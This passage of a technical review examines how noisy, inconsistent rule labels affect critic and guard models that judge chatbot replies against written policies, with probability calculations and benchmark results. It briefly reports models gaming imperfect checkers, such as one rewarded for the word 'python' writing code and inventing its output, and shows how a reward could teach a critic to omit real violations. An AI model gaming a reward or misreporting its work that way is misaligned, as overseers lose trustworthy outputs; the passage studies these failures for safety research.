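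The experts also separated cases that the policy settles from "underdetermined" ones, where a missing fact could change the outcome. An image of an injury, for example, might be acceptable in a medical lesson but not on a children's channel. Reviewers need to know the audience or purpose, as the Twitch annotators needed the chat log. A longer definition wouldn't help, because the wording may already be clear. The experts removed cases that stayed ambiguous after review, so the benchmark can't show how common Hart's kind of open case is.

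### A priority order for overlapping rules

Rules can also overlap without being vague. Suppose a chatbot agrees to write an anonymous note that insults a Jewish classmate with racial slurs. When Berlin and Swanda's four annotators labelled a request like this, two didn't mark it as harassment, probably because they had treated it as hate speech. Now suppose a policy has separate rules against insults, identity attacks and harassment. Three raters each think the note breaks all three rules, but the form lets them cite only one. The policy's writers then add an instruction to prioritize identity attacks, then harassment, then insults.

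| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules the rater believes the note breaks | all three | all three | all three |
| Rule cited before the priority order | insults | identity attacks | harassment |
| Rule cited after the priority order | identity attacks | identity attacks | identity attacks |

Agreement on the cited rule goes from none to complete, although nobody has changed their mind about the note and the violated-rule set still contains all three rules. If a developer records uncited rules as unbroken, the new labels will consistently train a critic to treat the note as neither an insult nor harassment. It is safer to collect the full set from each rater and apply the priority order afterwards, when choosing which rule to quote to the user.

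A priority order can also hide a real dispute. One rater might read the Bluesky insult that mentioned Christ as both an attack on Christians and an insult, while another reads it only as an insult. If identity attacks come first, the two raters cite different rules and the dispute is visible. If insults come first, both cite insults, and the labels don't show that they read the post differently.

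Some priority orders change which rules a post breaks as well as which one raters cite. OpenAI's moderation categories, which Berlin and Swanda reproduce, class hateful content about unprotected groups, such as chess players, as harassment. But the harassment category covers harassing language towards any target, so abuse of a protected group can still fall under both categories. If the three-rule policy excluded identity attacks from harassment, the note would break only two rules, and a label that omitted harassment would be correct. The instruction "identity attacks take priority over harassment" could, on its own, mean either that identity attacks don't count as harassment or that raters should cite the identity-attack rule when a post breaks both. Raters who interpret it differently will again report different sets of rules.

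## Calculations of what noisy rule labels cost a critic

When raters cite different rules for the same reply, the label a developer records is sometimes wrong or incomplete. A critic trained on such labels may learn less, and a test based on them may score it too low. Simple probability models can estimate both effects, but rule labels often violate the models' assumptions.

### The highest score a test can show

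Suppose every reply breaks exactly one of *K* rules. A rater picks the right rule with probability *q* and otherwise picks one of the other *K* − 1 at random, and raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both make the same mistake:

agreement = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²/(*K* − 1)

With two rules and 75% agreement, *q* is about 0.85. A critic that always names the right rule would therefore match a single rater only 85% of the time. A majority of three raters is right with probability *q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*), or about 94%, so the same critic would score 94% against majority labels. The number of rules makes little difference:

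| Agreement between two raters | One rater right (2 rules) | Majority of three right (2 rules) | One rater right (23 rules) | Majority of three right (23 rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 81% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 85% | 94% | 87% | 95% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% | 95% | 99% |

The model also assumes that every reply is equally hard, which is rarely true. Suppose instead that raters are always right on half the replies and guess at random on the other half. With two rules, they still agree 75% of the time, but a perfect critic matches a single rater only 75% of the time. Majority votes don't help, because the majority of three random guesses is still right only half the time. As long as raters are right at least half the time on every reply, the ceiling for 75% agreement lies between 75% and 85%. The 94% figure for majority labels is much less certain because it depends on errors being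 spread evenly across replies.

This range bears on an old dispute over whether agreement between annotators limits a classifier's performance. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) proposes that it is roughly the upper limit. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two annotators who labelled items with some randomness, and trained a model on 1,000 of their labels. The model agreed with the annotators at a kappa of about 0.35, while the annotators agreed with each other at only 0.16. In the coin-toss case, though, agreement is the ceiling, so neither claim holds for every dataset.

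Richie and colleagues then varied how noisy the annotators were, how far their standards differed, and how much information the model lacked. A model that always gave its most probable answer beat the annotators' agreement in 26 of 27 combinations. In the exception, the annotators were consistent and shared a standard but relied on information the model couldn't see. A critic that reads a post without the surrounding thread is in a similar position.

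A score above the usual level of human agreement isn't proof of accuracy either. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) describes models that scored above the usual agreement between doctors on a set of brain recordings. It explains that one team had labelled the whole set, so a model could learn to reproduce that team's judgement. A critic trained and tested on one policy team's citations could do the same.

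Label noise also makes critics look more alike. In the first example, a perfect critic scores 85% against single labels, and one that is right on 90% of replies scores 78%. The real gap of 10 points shrinks to 7, so if both critics judge the same replies, detecting the difference between them takes about twice as many replies.

### How much more data noisy labels require

Now suppose raters answer yes or no for one rule and give the wrong answer with probability *e*, whatever the reply. Imagine a phrase that is slightly more common in replies that break the rule. The recorded difference between replies with and without the phrase is only 1 − 2*e* times the true difference. Random variation in an average falls with the square root of the number of examples, so the critic needs about

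1/(1 − 2*e*)²

times as much data to detect the phrase's effect. At *e* = 0.2 this is about 2.8 times.

That figure applies when half the replies break the rule. If only one in ten does, the answer is nearly six times, because false alarms on the many compliant replies add variation without adding information. Let *v* be the true share of violations, *p* the recorded share, and *J* equal 1 minus the false-alarm rate minus the miss rate. The multiple is then

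*p*(1 − *p*) / (*J*² *v*(1 − *v*))

This multiple is exactly 1 divided by kappa, the chance-corrected agreement between two raters, if they make independent errors at the same rates. In this model, a kappa of 0.5 doubles the data needed and a kappa of 0.25 quadruples it. The multiple is larger for cues that almost determine the answer, although the critic needs few examples for those to begin with.

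*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checkers, reports that a noisy checker also shrinks the training signal in reinforcement learning by a factor of *J*. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calculates that when a whole group of test scores flips with probability *p*, the average update keeps its direction and shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*p*. It notes that this result is specific to that way of corrupting rewards.

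Unequal label noise makes some rules easier to learn than others. Suppose raters are wrong 5% of the time on a rule with obvious surface cues, such as a ban on giving drug doses, and 30% of the time on a rule against subtle condescension. If half the replies break each rule, a critic needs about 1.2 times as much data as it would with clean labels to learn the first rule, and 6.25 times as much to learn the second. If only one reply in ten breaks each rule, the multiples are about 1.7 and 15.6. A critic that sees the same number of examples of each will learn the obvious rule sooner and better. The low agreement on some of Sparrow's subtler rules suggests this problem, though agreement may be low partly because the chatbot rarely broke them.

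### Replies that break two rules

In the models so far, every disagreement is someone's mistake. Suppose that a reply breaks two rules, A and B, and that each rater reports one of them with equal probability. No rater is wrong, but two raters agree only half the time. A critic that must name one rule scores 50% against a single recorded label, however good it is. A perfect critic scores 100% if either rule counts as correct, or if it must name every broken rule and its answer is compared with the true set.

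The ceiling formula overestimates a perfect critic's score in this situation. Suppose the policy has 23 rules, 30% of replies break two of them in this way, and the rest break one. Two raters would then agree on 85% of replies. From that agreement rate, the formula gives a rater accuracy of 92% and predicts that a perfect critic would score 98% against a majority of three raters. The critic would actually score 85% against either one rater or a majority of three. If adding raters doesn't raise a strong critic's score, replies that break several rules are one possible reason.

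Adding raters can also remove a real violation from the labels. Suppose an output violates both A and B, but A is more noticeable and 70% of raters report it. A majority of three raters would name A 78% of the time, and a majority of 11 would name it 92% of the time. The labels would look cleaner with 11 raters but include fewer examples of B.

For a critic that learns each rule separately, this error is one-sided, because recorded violations are real but unrecorded ones may be real too. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) treats missing labels as a special case of noise whose rate depends on the true label. If raters record half of all violations of rule B, a well-trained critic will give a clear violation a probability of about 0.5, and doubling its output corrects the error. But raters may record a violation of B nearly always when it is the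 only violation and seldom when the output also violates rule A, and then no single multiplier corrects both cases.

### Errors that more raters make worse

*Checking the Checkers* defines an error as random if, given the correct verdict, it is independent of the question and the response, and as systematic if it depends on some property of the response. Averaging removes only random errors.

If many raters find a specific rule hard to apply, each might have a 60% chance of wrongly citing the catch-all rule when a reply breaks the specific one. The majority label would then be wrong 65% of the time with three raters, 75% with 11, and about 98% with 101. Adding raters therefore trains the critic more consistently to make the same mistake. This is a realistic worry, since most of the Twitch comments without a shared category had at least one vote for the catch-all.

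Reliance on surface cues does similar damage. If raters notice 95% of harassing replies that contain a slur but only 30% of those that don't, a majority of three would notice 22% of the replies without a slur. A critic that never flags harassment without a slur would match the majority labels on 78% of those replies but be wrong about all of them.

Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, measured how such habits distort test scores. They generated 3,000 items with known labels, corrupted the labels to imitate human coders, and trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the items. They scored it on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted labels and the true ones. When the simulated coders erred at random, the network was more accurate than its score against the corrupted labels suggested, because it was right on some of the mislabeled items.

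When coders overused one of the five labels, the ordinary score could be too high because the network had learned to overuse the same label. If the features were only weakly related to the labels, this could happen even at a kappa above 0.8, which many researchers treat as safe. With very strong features, it happened only when kappa was below about 0.55. Real policies are far more complicated than five labels and one feature, but the effect requires only that coders share a habit the critic can detect.

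Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for such habits by taking only the items on which two coders disagree and testing whether one coder's label predicts the other's. This can work when coders choose among many rules, but not when they answer a yes/no question about one rule, because every disagreement then pairs a "yes" with a "no". Comparing how often each coder answers "yes" is more useful in that case, although it would not reveal a habit that both coders share.

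Asking an automated judge the same question several times has the same weakness. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) collected three verdicts from GPT-5.5 on whether responses met particular criteria, and only 1.3% of individual verdicts differed from the majority. A judge that misread a criterion the same way each time would also have looked consistent.

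Errors that coincide with the critic's own mistakes are especially harmful. *SIMIT* (2026), a study of image-and-text models that train on examples they generate themselves, measures this with

δ = Cov(*L*, *M*) / Var(*M*)

where *L* is 1 if the training label is wrong and *M* is 1 if the untrained model is wrong. This equals the label error rate where the model is already wrong minus the rate where it is right. Suppose a critic is wrong on 30 of 100 replies and ten labels are wrong. If the label errors are spread evenly, δ is 0. If all ten fall among the critic's 30 mistakes, δ is 0.33, and training reinforces those mistakes. Rule labels could easily have a high δ, because a fault that raters tend to miss is probably one that an untrained model misses too.

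### Experiments that corrupt labels on purpose

The clearest experimental comparison of random and systematic errors is in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, rewarding each answer that a checker accepted. They built different errors into the checker.

| Error in the checker | Result |
|---|---|
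| Flips some verdicts at random | slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers that are nearly right | accuracy stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | accuracy stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | accuracy falls to nearly zero |

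The two keywords had different effects because they encouraged different habits. A model could begin with "Certainly" and still work through the sum, but rewarding "python" led it to write code and invent the output. The checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. By analogy, if a judge accepts the catch-all rule for any bad reply, a critic could always earn reward by citing that rule and might stop learning to tell the specific rules apart. The analogy is loose because Egashira and colleagues tested neither critics nor written rules.

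*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that accuracy on mathematics problems fell steadily as the share of wrong annotations rose, with a measurable loss at 20–30% and no safe level. Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with noise that only slows learning, because a model with a fixed amount of training can't make up the delay. The formula for the amount of data needed has no safe level either, since flipping even 1% of labels adds about 4%.

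Wrong annotations can also be systematic. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, which concentrates the errors where the model already fails. Tolerance for these errors varied by model. On one mathematics dataset, a Llama model learned the corrupted answers almost as quickly as the clean ones.

High final scores on mathematics tests are doubtful evidence that a method tolerates noise. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites a study in which completely random rewards produced large gains on one such test because of a quirk in the training algorithm.

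Yazdani and colleagues studied errors more like those in rule labels. They train chatbots on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a response should meet, and they corrupted the verdicts on individual criteria. They then compared the direction of the resulting training signal with that of the clean one, with 100% similarity meaning the same direction. When they confined the errors to a fixed 30% of the criteria at a corruption level of 20%, similarity fell to 35–50%, depending on the dataset. If the 20% refers to all verdicts, about two-thirds of those on the affected criteria were wrong.

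Yazdani and colleagues also tested a method that estimates how informative each criterion is about overall quality. Under this corruption, it improved similarity by 3 to 7 points and beat counting the satisfied criteria in all 19 comparisons. But when the judge was lenient towards longer responses, it did worse in all 19. A correction designed for unreliable criteria can therefore make results worse if the real problem is a bias that affects all the criteria.

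*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports the effect of randomly swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on pairs of replies before training a reward model, which scores replies by how much people would prefer them. With 10% of pairs swapped, accuracy at picking the preferred reply fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the two replies' scores was more sensitive, halving at 16% swapped for one model and 33% for the other. Swapping half the pairs left no information in the labels. The scores then correlated with reply length at 0.39, compared with 0.16 for clean labels, as these models relied more on this surface feature when the real signal was weaker.

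*An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) suggests a better way to test rule labels. Concept bottleneck models identify named features, such as a bird's wing colour, before they classify an image. One of the paper's tests swaps feature labels only within a related group, much as a rater might confuse harassment with insults.

None of these experiments changes the cited rule while leaving the verdict the same. A direct test could start with outputs labeled with every rule they violate, then replace the same number of citations with random rules in one version, closely related rules in another and the catch-all in a third. Training a critic on each version and scoring it against the original labels would show how much the pattern of errors matters.

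### What each remedy assumes

Suppose ten raters each name the main rule that the headache reply breaks. Six cite medical advice, three cite assumptions about the user, and one cites a catch-all rule. Different methods would turn the same votes into different lessons for the critic:

| Method | Lesson from this reply | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | medical advice | one rule is right and most raters find it |
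| Soft labels | 60% medical advice, 30% assumptions, 10% catch-all | the split is what the critic should learn |
| Model of annotator error | very probably medical advice | one rule is right and raters err independently |
| Noise-corrected loss | medical advice, with an adjusted penalty | the error rates are known |
| Partial-label learning | one of the three cited rules | the right rule is among them |

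A **yes/no question for each rule** needs new answers, so it can't be applied to these ten votes. It is the only approach here that would let a rater report both faults without ranking them. Judging each of 1,078 dialogues twice against each of Sparrow's 23 rules would take almost 50,000 judgements. False alarms also accumulate across rules. If a rater wrongly answers "yes" 5% of the time on each of 23 rules, 69% of fully compliant replies will receive at least one false citation. Taking the majority of three independent raters for each rule lowers this to 15%.

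**Soft labels** keep the proportions of the votes instead of only the winning label. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) tests similar training strategies on arguments with unstated premises, where disagreement may reflect real ambiguity. With rule labels, however, a 60–30 split could mean that the reply breaks both rules or that raters can't agree which one it breaks. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) tries to separate disagreement inherent in an item from the unreliability of individual annotators. That is hard to do from the votes alone, and *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) notes the same difficulty with careless errors in toxicity ratings. Soft labels are more useful when raters answer a yes/no question about one rule, because a 60–40 split can then only concern that rule.

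**Models of annotator error** go back to Dawid and Skene in 1979. Their method guesses the true labels, uses those guesses to estimate each annotator's error rates, then uses the rates to improve the guesses, repeating until the guesses stop changing. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) credits this approach with separating an annotator's systematic bias from random error. The method works when annotators have different biases. If most of them overuse the catch-all, it will tend to accept the catch-all as the true label and mark the careful minority as unreliable. *STABLEVAL* (2026), which also assumes that annotators err independently when evaluating AI systems, acknowledges that it may fail when annotators share biases.

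These models also need enough overlapping labels. Two raters' yes-or-no answers on the same replies provide three independent proportions, but the model has five unknowns: the true violation rate and two error rates for each rater. Three raters provide seven proportions for seven unknowns, which is just enough. For a choice among 23 rules, each rater has 506 separate error rates, and most of them are for mistakes that rarely or never appear in a dataset.

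**Noise-corrected losses** change the penalty that a model receives during training. Natarajan and colleagues proposed the best-known version in 2013. Let *a* be the false-alarm rate, *m* the miss rate, and *L*(yes) and *L*(no) the penalties the critic would receive if the true answer were yes or no. For a recorded "yes", the corrected penalty is

[(1 − *a*)*L*(yes) − *m* *L*(no)] / (1 − *a* − *m*)

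With both rates at 0.2, this is 1.33*L*(yes) − 0.33*L*(no). Averaged over the errors, the critic's penalty is the same as with clean labels. But the correction doesn't restore the lost information, so the critic still needs more data.

*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the need to know the error rates the bottleneck of these methods. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) estimates one of these rates by having a second checker review answers that a strict checker rejected. A developer could similarly ask a second rater about a sample of unticked rules. The rates can also vary from reply to reply. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) describes a correction that allows for this, but it requires the error rates for each reply, which nobody has in practice.

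*CCMN* (Xie and Huang, 2021) extends the correction to items with several labels, each with its own error rates, so 23 rules need only 46 rates. However, it assumes that the chance of missing a violation depends only on whether the reply breaks that rule. This assumption fails for forms that ask for the main rule, because raters omit a rule more often when the reply has a worse fault.

**Partial-label learning** gives the model a list of candidates that is supposed to include the right answer, and the model uses other examples to identify it. The ordinary version assumes only one candidate is correct, so it would force a choice between the two faults in the headache reply. A multi-label version, which Xie and Huang also implement, allows several correct candidates. The list could include every rule that any rater cited, provided that the raters together missed nothing. If each of three raters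 has an independent 50% chance of reporting a violation, the combined list will omit it one time in eight.

Per-rule questions are the best choice for a new dataset, at least for a sample large enough to show what errors the cheaper labels contain. The other methods can then use measured error rates instead of guesses. None of these methods can detect a misreading that every rater shares. That requires comparing the raters' answers with those of someone who doesn't share the misreading, such as the policy's author.

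### Checking a citation against the corrected reply

Many critics learn from pairs of rejected and corrected replies, and the corrected reply gives some evidence of whether the rater cited the right rule. If a rater cites the medical-advice rule, the rejected reply should break that rule and the corrected one should follow it. Nobody appears to have published a test of this check, so the following analysis is inference.

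The check identifies the rule only when the edit repairs a single violation. If someone deletes only "at your age" from the headache reply, the reply passes the assumptions rule but fails the medical-advice rule because it still includes the dose. If the edit also removes the dose, the reply passes both rules, and the check can't show whether the list is complete or which fault led to the rejection.

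Suppose a judge applies the cited rule to both replies and is wrong 10% of the time, independently each time. The pass rates would be as follows:

| Cited rule | Passes if the judge reads only the rejected reply | Passes if the judge reads both |
|---|---|---|
| Broken, and the edit repaired it | 90% | 81% |
| Broken, but the edit left it in place | 90% | 9% |
| Never broken | 10% | 9% |

Reading the corrected reply mainly helps exclude faults that the edit didn't address. It hardly helps exclude citations of a rule that neither reply breaks, because it lowers the pass rates for right and wrong citations by the same proportion.

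The judge's errors probably won't be independent, since the two replies share most of their text. If the judge misreads a passage that stays the same, it will report a violation both times and the citation will fail, as it should. If it misreads words that the edit removed, the wrong citation will pass. For example, a judge that treats "at your age" as medical advice would report a violation before the phrase is deleted and, if it also overlooks the dose, none afterwards. The check is therefore weakest against the confusion that a critic is most likely to learn from such a pair.

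Asking editors to repair one fault at a time would make the check more informative. The headache reply would need two edits, one for the invented age and one for the dose, and each edit would correspond to a different rule. This takes more work, and it works only for faults that the editor has noticed. Keeping only pairs with a single small edit would take less work, but the critic's data would then include few replies with several faults, and raters are most likely to cite different rules for those replies.

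## Models trained to name the rules an output breaks

Several research teams have tested whether models can list every rule a conversation breaks instead of giving only a verdict. Models also made most of the reference labels in these tests, so the scores measure how closely models agree in their reading of a policy more than they measure agreement with human judgement.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding of these tests. It has 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The 3,000 policies contain 61,699 distinct rules, and the chatbot breaks about six rules per case on average.

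### Four kinds of rule

In one published example, the founder of a startup wants to store voice recordings from smart-home devices without asking for consent each time. The chatbot helps, while repeatedly suggesting a lawyer. Its policies contain four kinds of rule:

| Kind of rule | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | covers something that the conversation settles | no database fields for storing recordings if the user wants to avoid consent checks |
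| Distractor | shares the topic, but the chatbot did nothing it covers | no instructions for scraping voice recordings from websites |
| Exception | replaces another rule in some circumstances | if the user's boss is pushing for this, the chatbot may give the fields but must warn that the boss's authority needs legal verification |
| Conditional | adds a requirement to another rule | if a friend's voice samples come from a home device, recommending legal review is not enough, and the chatbot must also tell the user to delete them |

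The basic policies have about 16 rules, each either decisive or a distractor. The next level adds exceptions and conditionals and has about 29 rules. The hardest level has about 33 rules and rewrites the policy as an invented regulation with its own terms, so that a model can't rely on prior knowledge of privacy law. For example, a conversation enters "Contested Standing" when the user claims an exemption that the chatbot hasn't verified.

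An exception can change which rule a critic should cite without changing the verdict. The chatbot gave database fields to the founder, which breaks the decisive rule in the basic policy. When the exception applies, the same answer no longer breaks that rule, but according to the reference it breaks the exception because the warning was inadequate. A critic that had learned to link this answer to the first rule would still reject it but would cite the wrong rule.

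People could reasonably dispute that label. The chatbot did tell the founder that authority claims "need verification" and recommended consulting a professional. This was presumably judged too weak for the reference labels because the exception calls for a warning about independent legal verification before implementation. A less strict reader would accept the warning and cite neither rule.

### How often models find the complete list

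Zhang and colleagues tested models in two ways. In the main test, the model reads the whole policy and lists the violated rules. In the alternative, the model is given the relevant parts of the policy and judges one rule at a time, and the researchers combine its answers. The alternative also works for guard models that can only answer yes or no.

| Model | How it reads the policy | Exact match, basic | With exceptions | Invented regulation |
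|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | whole policy | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These figures exclude cases that a model refused to judge (7.9% for GPT-5.5 in the main test). Developers have released stronger models since, so the table is a better guide to which steps are difficult than to what the best models can do now.

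Exact match can give low scores on long lists even when a model judges most rules correctly. A model that judges each of 16 rules correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors, gets the whole list right only 52% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also report how many individual rules the models got wrong. By those figures, GPT-5.5 made about 0.6 errors per case on basic policies (roughly 4% of the rules), one on policies with exceptions (roughly 4%), and two to three under the invented regulations (roughly 6–9%).

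Much of the drop from 54.0% to 35.3% therefore comes from having more rules to judge. The second 4% is slightly low because it includes conditional rules, which models should never list. They should list only the rule that the conditional tightens. Without the conditionals, the error rate is about 5%.

Judging one rule at a time helped most when policies had exceptions, probably because the model no longer had to work out which exceptions affected which rules. GPT-5.5 did worse this way on basic policies. Seeing neighbouring rules together may help a model decide which one fits, though the test wasn't designed to show this.

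Some errors under the invented regulations concern only which rule number to report. GPT-5.5's rate of wrongly citing a conditional rule rose from 2% per case to 26%. In one published case, it correctly cited a base rule but also listed two conditional rules that tighten it. It made other mistakes in that case, but the two extra citations alone would have been enough to fail it. A person who cited a base rule along with the rules that tighten it would be making the same kind of error, and calling that a disagreement about the chatbot's conduct would be misleading.

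### Matching the topic or the conduct

Distractor rules test whether a model cites a rule just because it concerns the same subject as the conversation. The models do fairly well on this test. Distractors make up slightly more than half the rules in the basic policies, but most errors, often more than 90%, are on decisive rules. If GPT-5.5 fits that pattern, it wrongly cited fewer than 1% of distractors and misjudged about 7% of decisive rules.

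When GPT-5.5 did cite a distractor, it had usually ignored a qualifier in the rule. For example, one rule bans giving exact retention periods or deletion deadlines for biometric data. A chatbot had said to delete the data "after the event, perhaps", and GPT-5.5 counted this as a violation even though the timing wasn't exact. Zhang and colleagues attribute 58% of the distractor errors they sampled to ignored qualifiers.

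The same weakness appeared in a subtler form on decisive rules. One of these rules prohibits suggesting that an AI could qualify as a co-author because of how much text it wrote. The chatbot said that "some might argue it deserves credit" but that most academic guidelines don't allow it. GPT-5.5 cited the rule, apparently because the words matched, without checking whether the chatbot endorsed the view. Mistakes of this kind made up 54% of the sampled errors on decisive rules.

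Current models rarely cite a rule that is merely on topic, but they are less reliable when words that match a rule appear in a quotation, a denial or a hedge. More reasoning did little to fix this. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to very high made little difference on basic policies, although it added 5.5 points on policies with exceptions and 14.5 points on the invented regulations, using a score that allows some errors. Extra reasoning seems to help a model more with keeping track of a complicated policy than with deciding what a sentence means.

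The distractor test is also easier than the choice a rule-citing critic often faces. Some distractors have little to do with the conversation, such as a ban on revealing home addresses in the discussion of voice recordings. A critic choosing between harassment and insults has two rules that both nearly fit. Zhang and colleagues' results don't show how often models confuse such similar rules.

### Training pairs that differ in one respect

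Feng and colleagues try to prevent topic matching during training. Their dataset, AdaptiveSafety, has 10,939 training examples and 1,000 test examples, most of them records of software agents using tools. Many form counterfactual pairs, in which the two examples differ in either the policy or the behaviour.

For the headache reply, a policy pair could keep the reply unchanged but change the medical rule to permit ordinary doses of common painkillers. The reply would then break only the rule on assumptions, instead of both rules. A behavioural pair could keep the policy and delete the dose from the reply, with the same result. A critic that responds only to the topic would give the same answer for both members of a pair, so at least one answer would be wrong.

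Feng and colleagues also shuffle the rules, change their identifiers and add relevant rules that the agent didn't break. This should stop a model from learning, for instance, that rule 3 usually means a privacy violation.

It is unclear how much the pairs help. Feng and colleagues publish no comparison with a model trained without the pairs, and they score each example individually. Counting a pair as correct only when the model gets both examples right would test more directly whether it follows the policy and the facts.

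### What 77% exact match includes

The largest AdaGuard model, with eight billion parameters, gives the complete set of violated rules for 77.1% of the test examples. But half of the examples are compliant, so a model that always answered "no violation" would score 50%.

The published precision and recall make it possible to separate the two halves. AdaGuard-8B correctly passed 484 of the 500 compliant examples, which leaves 287 exact matches among the 500 violating ones. The same calculation for other models gives these results:

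| Model | Verdict correct | Exact match, all examples | Exact match, violating examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 77.1% | 57.4% |
| AdaGuard-4B | 89.3% | 76.6% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 52.7% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72.1% | 61.0% | 43.2% |
| Jev | 82.4% | 57.6% | 38.6% |

The last column is the most informative for a critic that must explain a rejection, and it changes the ranking. Gemini scores higher than GPT-5.2 across all examples because it passes more of the compliant ones, but GPT-5.2 finds the complete set of broken rules more often when there is a violation. Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each rule, has the best verdicts of the three outside models but finds the complete set least often.

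Even 57% can't be compared directly with the SafePyramid scores. The published recall figures are consistent with 683 violated rules across the 500 violating examples in the AdaptiveSafety test set, or about 1.4 per example, so at least 317 of those examples break exactly one rule. AdaGuard-8B named 527 rules, of which 448 were in the reference, for a rule-level F1 of 74.1%, a score that penalizes both wrong and missed citations.

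By the same calculation, GPT-5.2 cited far more rules, 1,209 in all, of which 534 matched the reference. Some of the other 675 are surely mistakes, since GPT-5.2 also flagged about 200 compliant examples. Others could be real violations that the reference omits. People would have to read a sample of the extra citations to tell the two apart, and Feng and colleagues report no such check.

### A reward that depends on complete labels

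After ordinary supervised training, Feng and colleagues refine AdaGuard with reinforcement learning. The reward is 1 for an exact answer and −1 for an invalid one, such as a rule number that isn't in the policy. For any other answer that lists rules in policy order, it simplifies to

reward = −0.5 + 1.25*F*

where *F* is their measure of overlap with the reference (twice the shared rules over the combined length of the two lists). Long answers can lose up to another 0.05, which the examples here ignore. If the reference is {2, 5}, the rewards are:

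| Model's answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| {2, 5} | 1 |
| {2, 3, 5} | 0.50 |
| {2} | 0.33 |
| {2, 3} | 0.13 |
| {3} | −0.50 |
| no violation | −0.50 |

Partial credit is a clear improvement on rewarding only the verdict, because a model that finds one of two violations can score higher by finding the other. But the reward penalises citing a neighbouring rule as heavily as missing the fault. For example, if rule 3 bans insults and a reply breaks the rules on harassment and threats, answering {3} correctly flags the reply as faulty and roughly identifies the problem, but it scores the same −0.5 as passing the reply. The training method compares eight answers to each example, so if all eight score −0.5, the reward doesn't favour any of them.

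The reward also penalises a correct answer when the reference is incomplete. If an annotator recorded only rule 2 although the reply also breaks rule 5, the correct answer {2, 5} earns 0.33 and the incomplete answer {2} earns 1. Reporting both rules earns more on average only if annotators record rule 5 more than half the time. If they record it 40% of the time, the full answer averages 0.60 and the incomplete one 0.73, so a model trained on such labels would learn to leave out a real violation.

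The effect is different when each label names only the main rule. Suppose half the annotators label replies like the one about headaches as medical advice and the other half label them as assumptions. Citing either rule alone gets an average reward of 0.25, while citing both gets 0.33, so the critic does better by giving the complete answer, although no annotator gave it. But if 60% choose medical advice, citing that rule alone gets 0.40, and the critic does better by dropping the other. Citing one rule becomes the better choice at about 56%, so a small difference in how noticeable two faults are can decide whether the critic reports both.

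These thresholds are approximate, because the training method rescales the rewards within each group of eight answers. This stage also changed AdaGuard's results little. Exact match on AdaptiveSafety rose from 76.2% to 77.1% for the 8B model and fell from 77.2% to 76.6% for the 4B model. These are single runs, and the earlier scores come from a slightly different evaluation. AdaGuard's ability to cite rules probably came mostly from supervised training, which would also teach a model to reproduce incomplete labels.

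### A guard that answers only pass or fail

In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model that reads a custom policy but gives only a verdict of PASS or FAIL, with an optional explanation. For their training data, GPT-4o judged each rule separately, because general-purpose models do best with one rule at a time. The researchers then merged these judgments into a single verdict, which was FAIL if any rule was broken, and trained the model to predict that verdict instead of the rule-level labels.

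DynaGuard is better than AdaGuard at that simpler task on DynaGuard's own benchmark, DynaBench. In tests by Feng and colleagues, the 8B version of DynaGuard gave the correct verdict on 80.1% of DynaBench cases, and AdaGuard-8B on 76.8%. AdaGuard did better on AdaptiveSafety, scoring 89.5% to DynaGuard's 64.1%. The models may have specialised, since DynaBench consists of chatbot conversations and AdaptiveSafety is mostly about agents using tools. But a model can also learn how one team resolves unclear cases, which helps only on that team's test.

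A verdict-only guard can still produce a list of broken rules if someone asks it about each rule in turn, as DeepMind did with Sparrow's classifier. Zhang and colleagues tried this with DynaGuard-8B, which found the complete set of broken rules for 6.5% of the basic policies and almost none of the others. DynaGuard was trained to detect whether any rule in a policy was broken, and this apparently didn't prepare it to judge closely related safety rules one by one.

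DynaBench also shows how much the gap between verdict accuracy and exact match depends on the test. The published recall figures are consistent with exactly one recorded violation in each of its 267 violating cases. GPT-5.2 flagged 200 of these cases and named the recorded rule and no others in 199, so its exact match (82.9%) is almost the same as its verdict accuracy (83.1%). On AdaptiveSafety, the gap is 23 points. Hoover and colleagues built each violating DynaBench conversation from a short written description of how the agent breaks the policy, which probably makes the intended rule easy to identify.

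### Critics that learn from their own revisions

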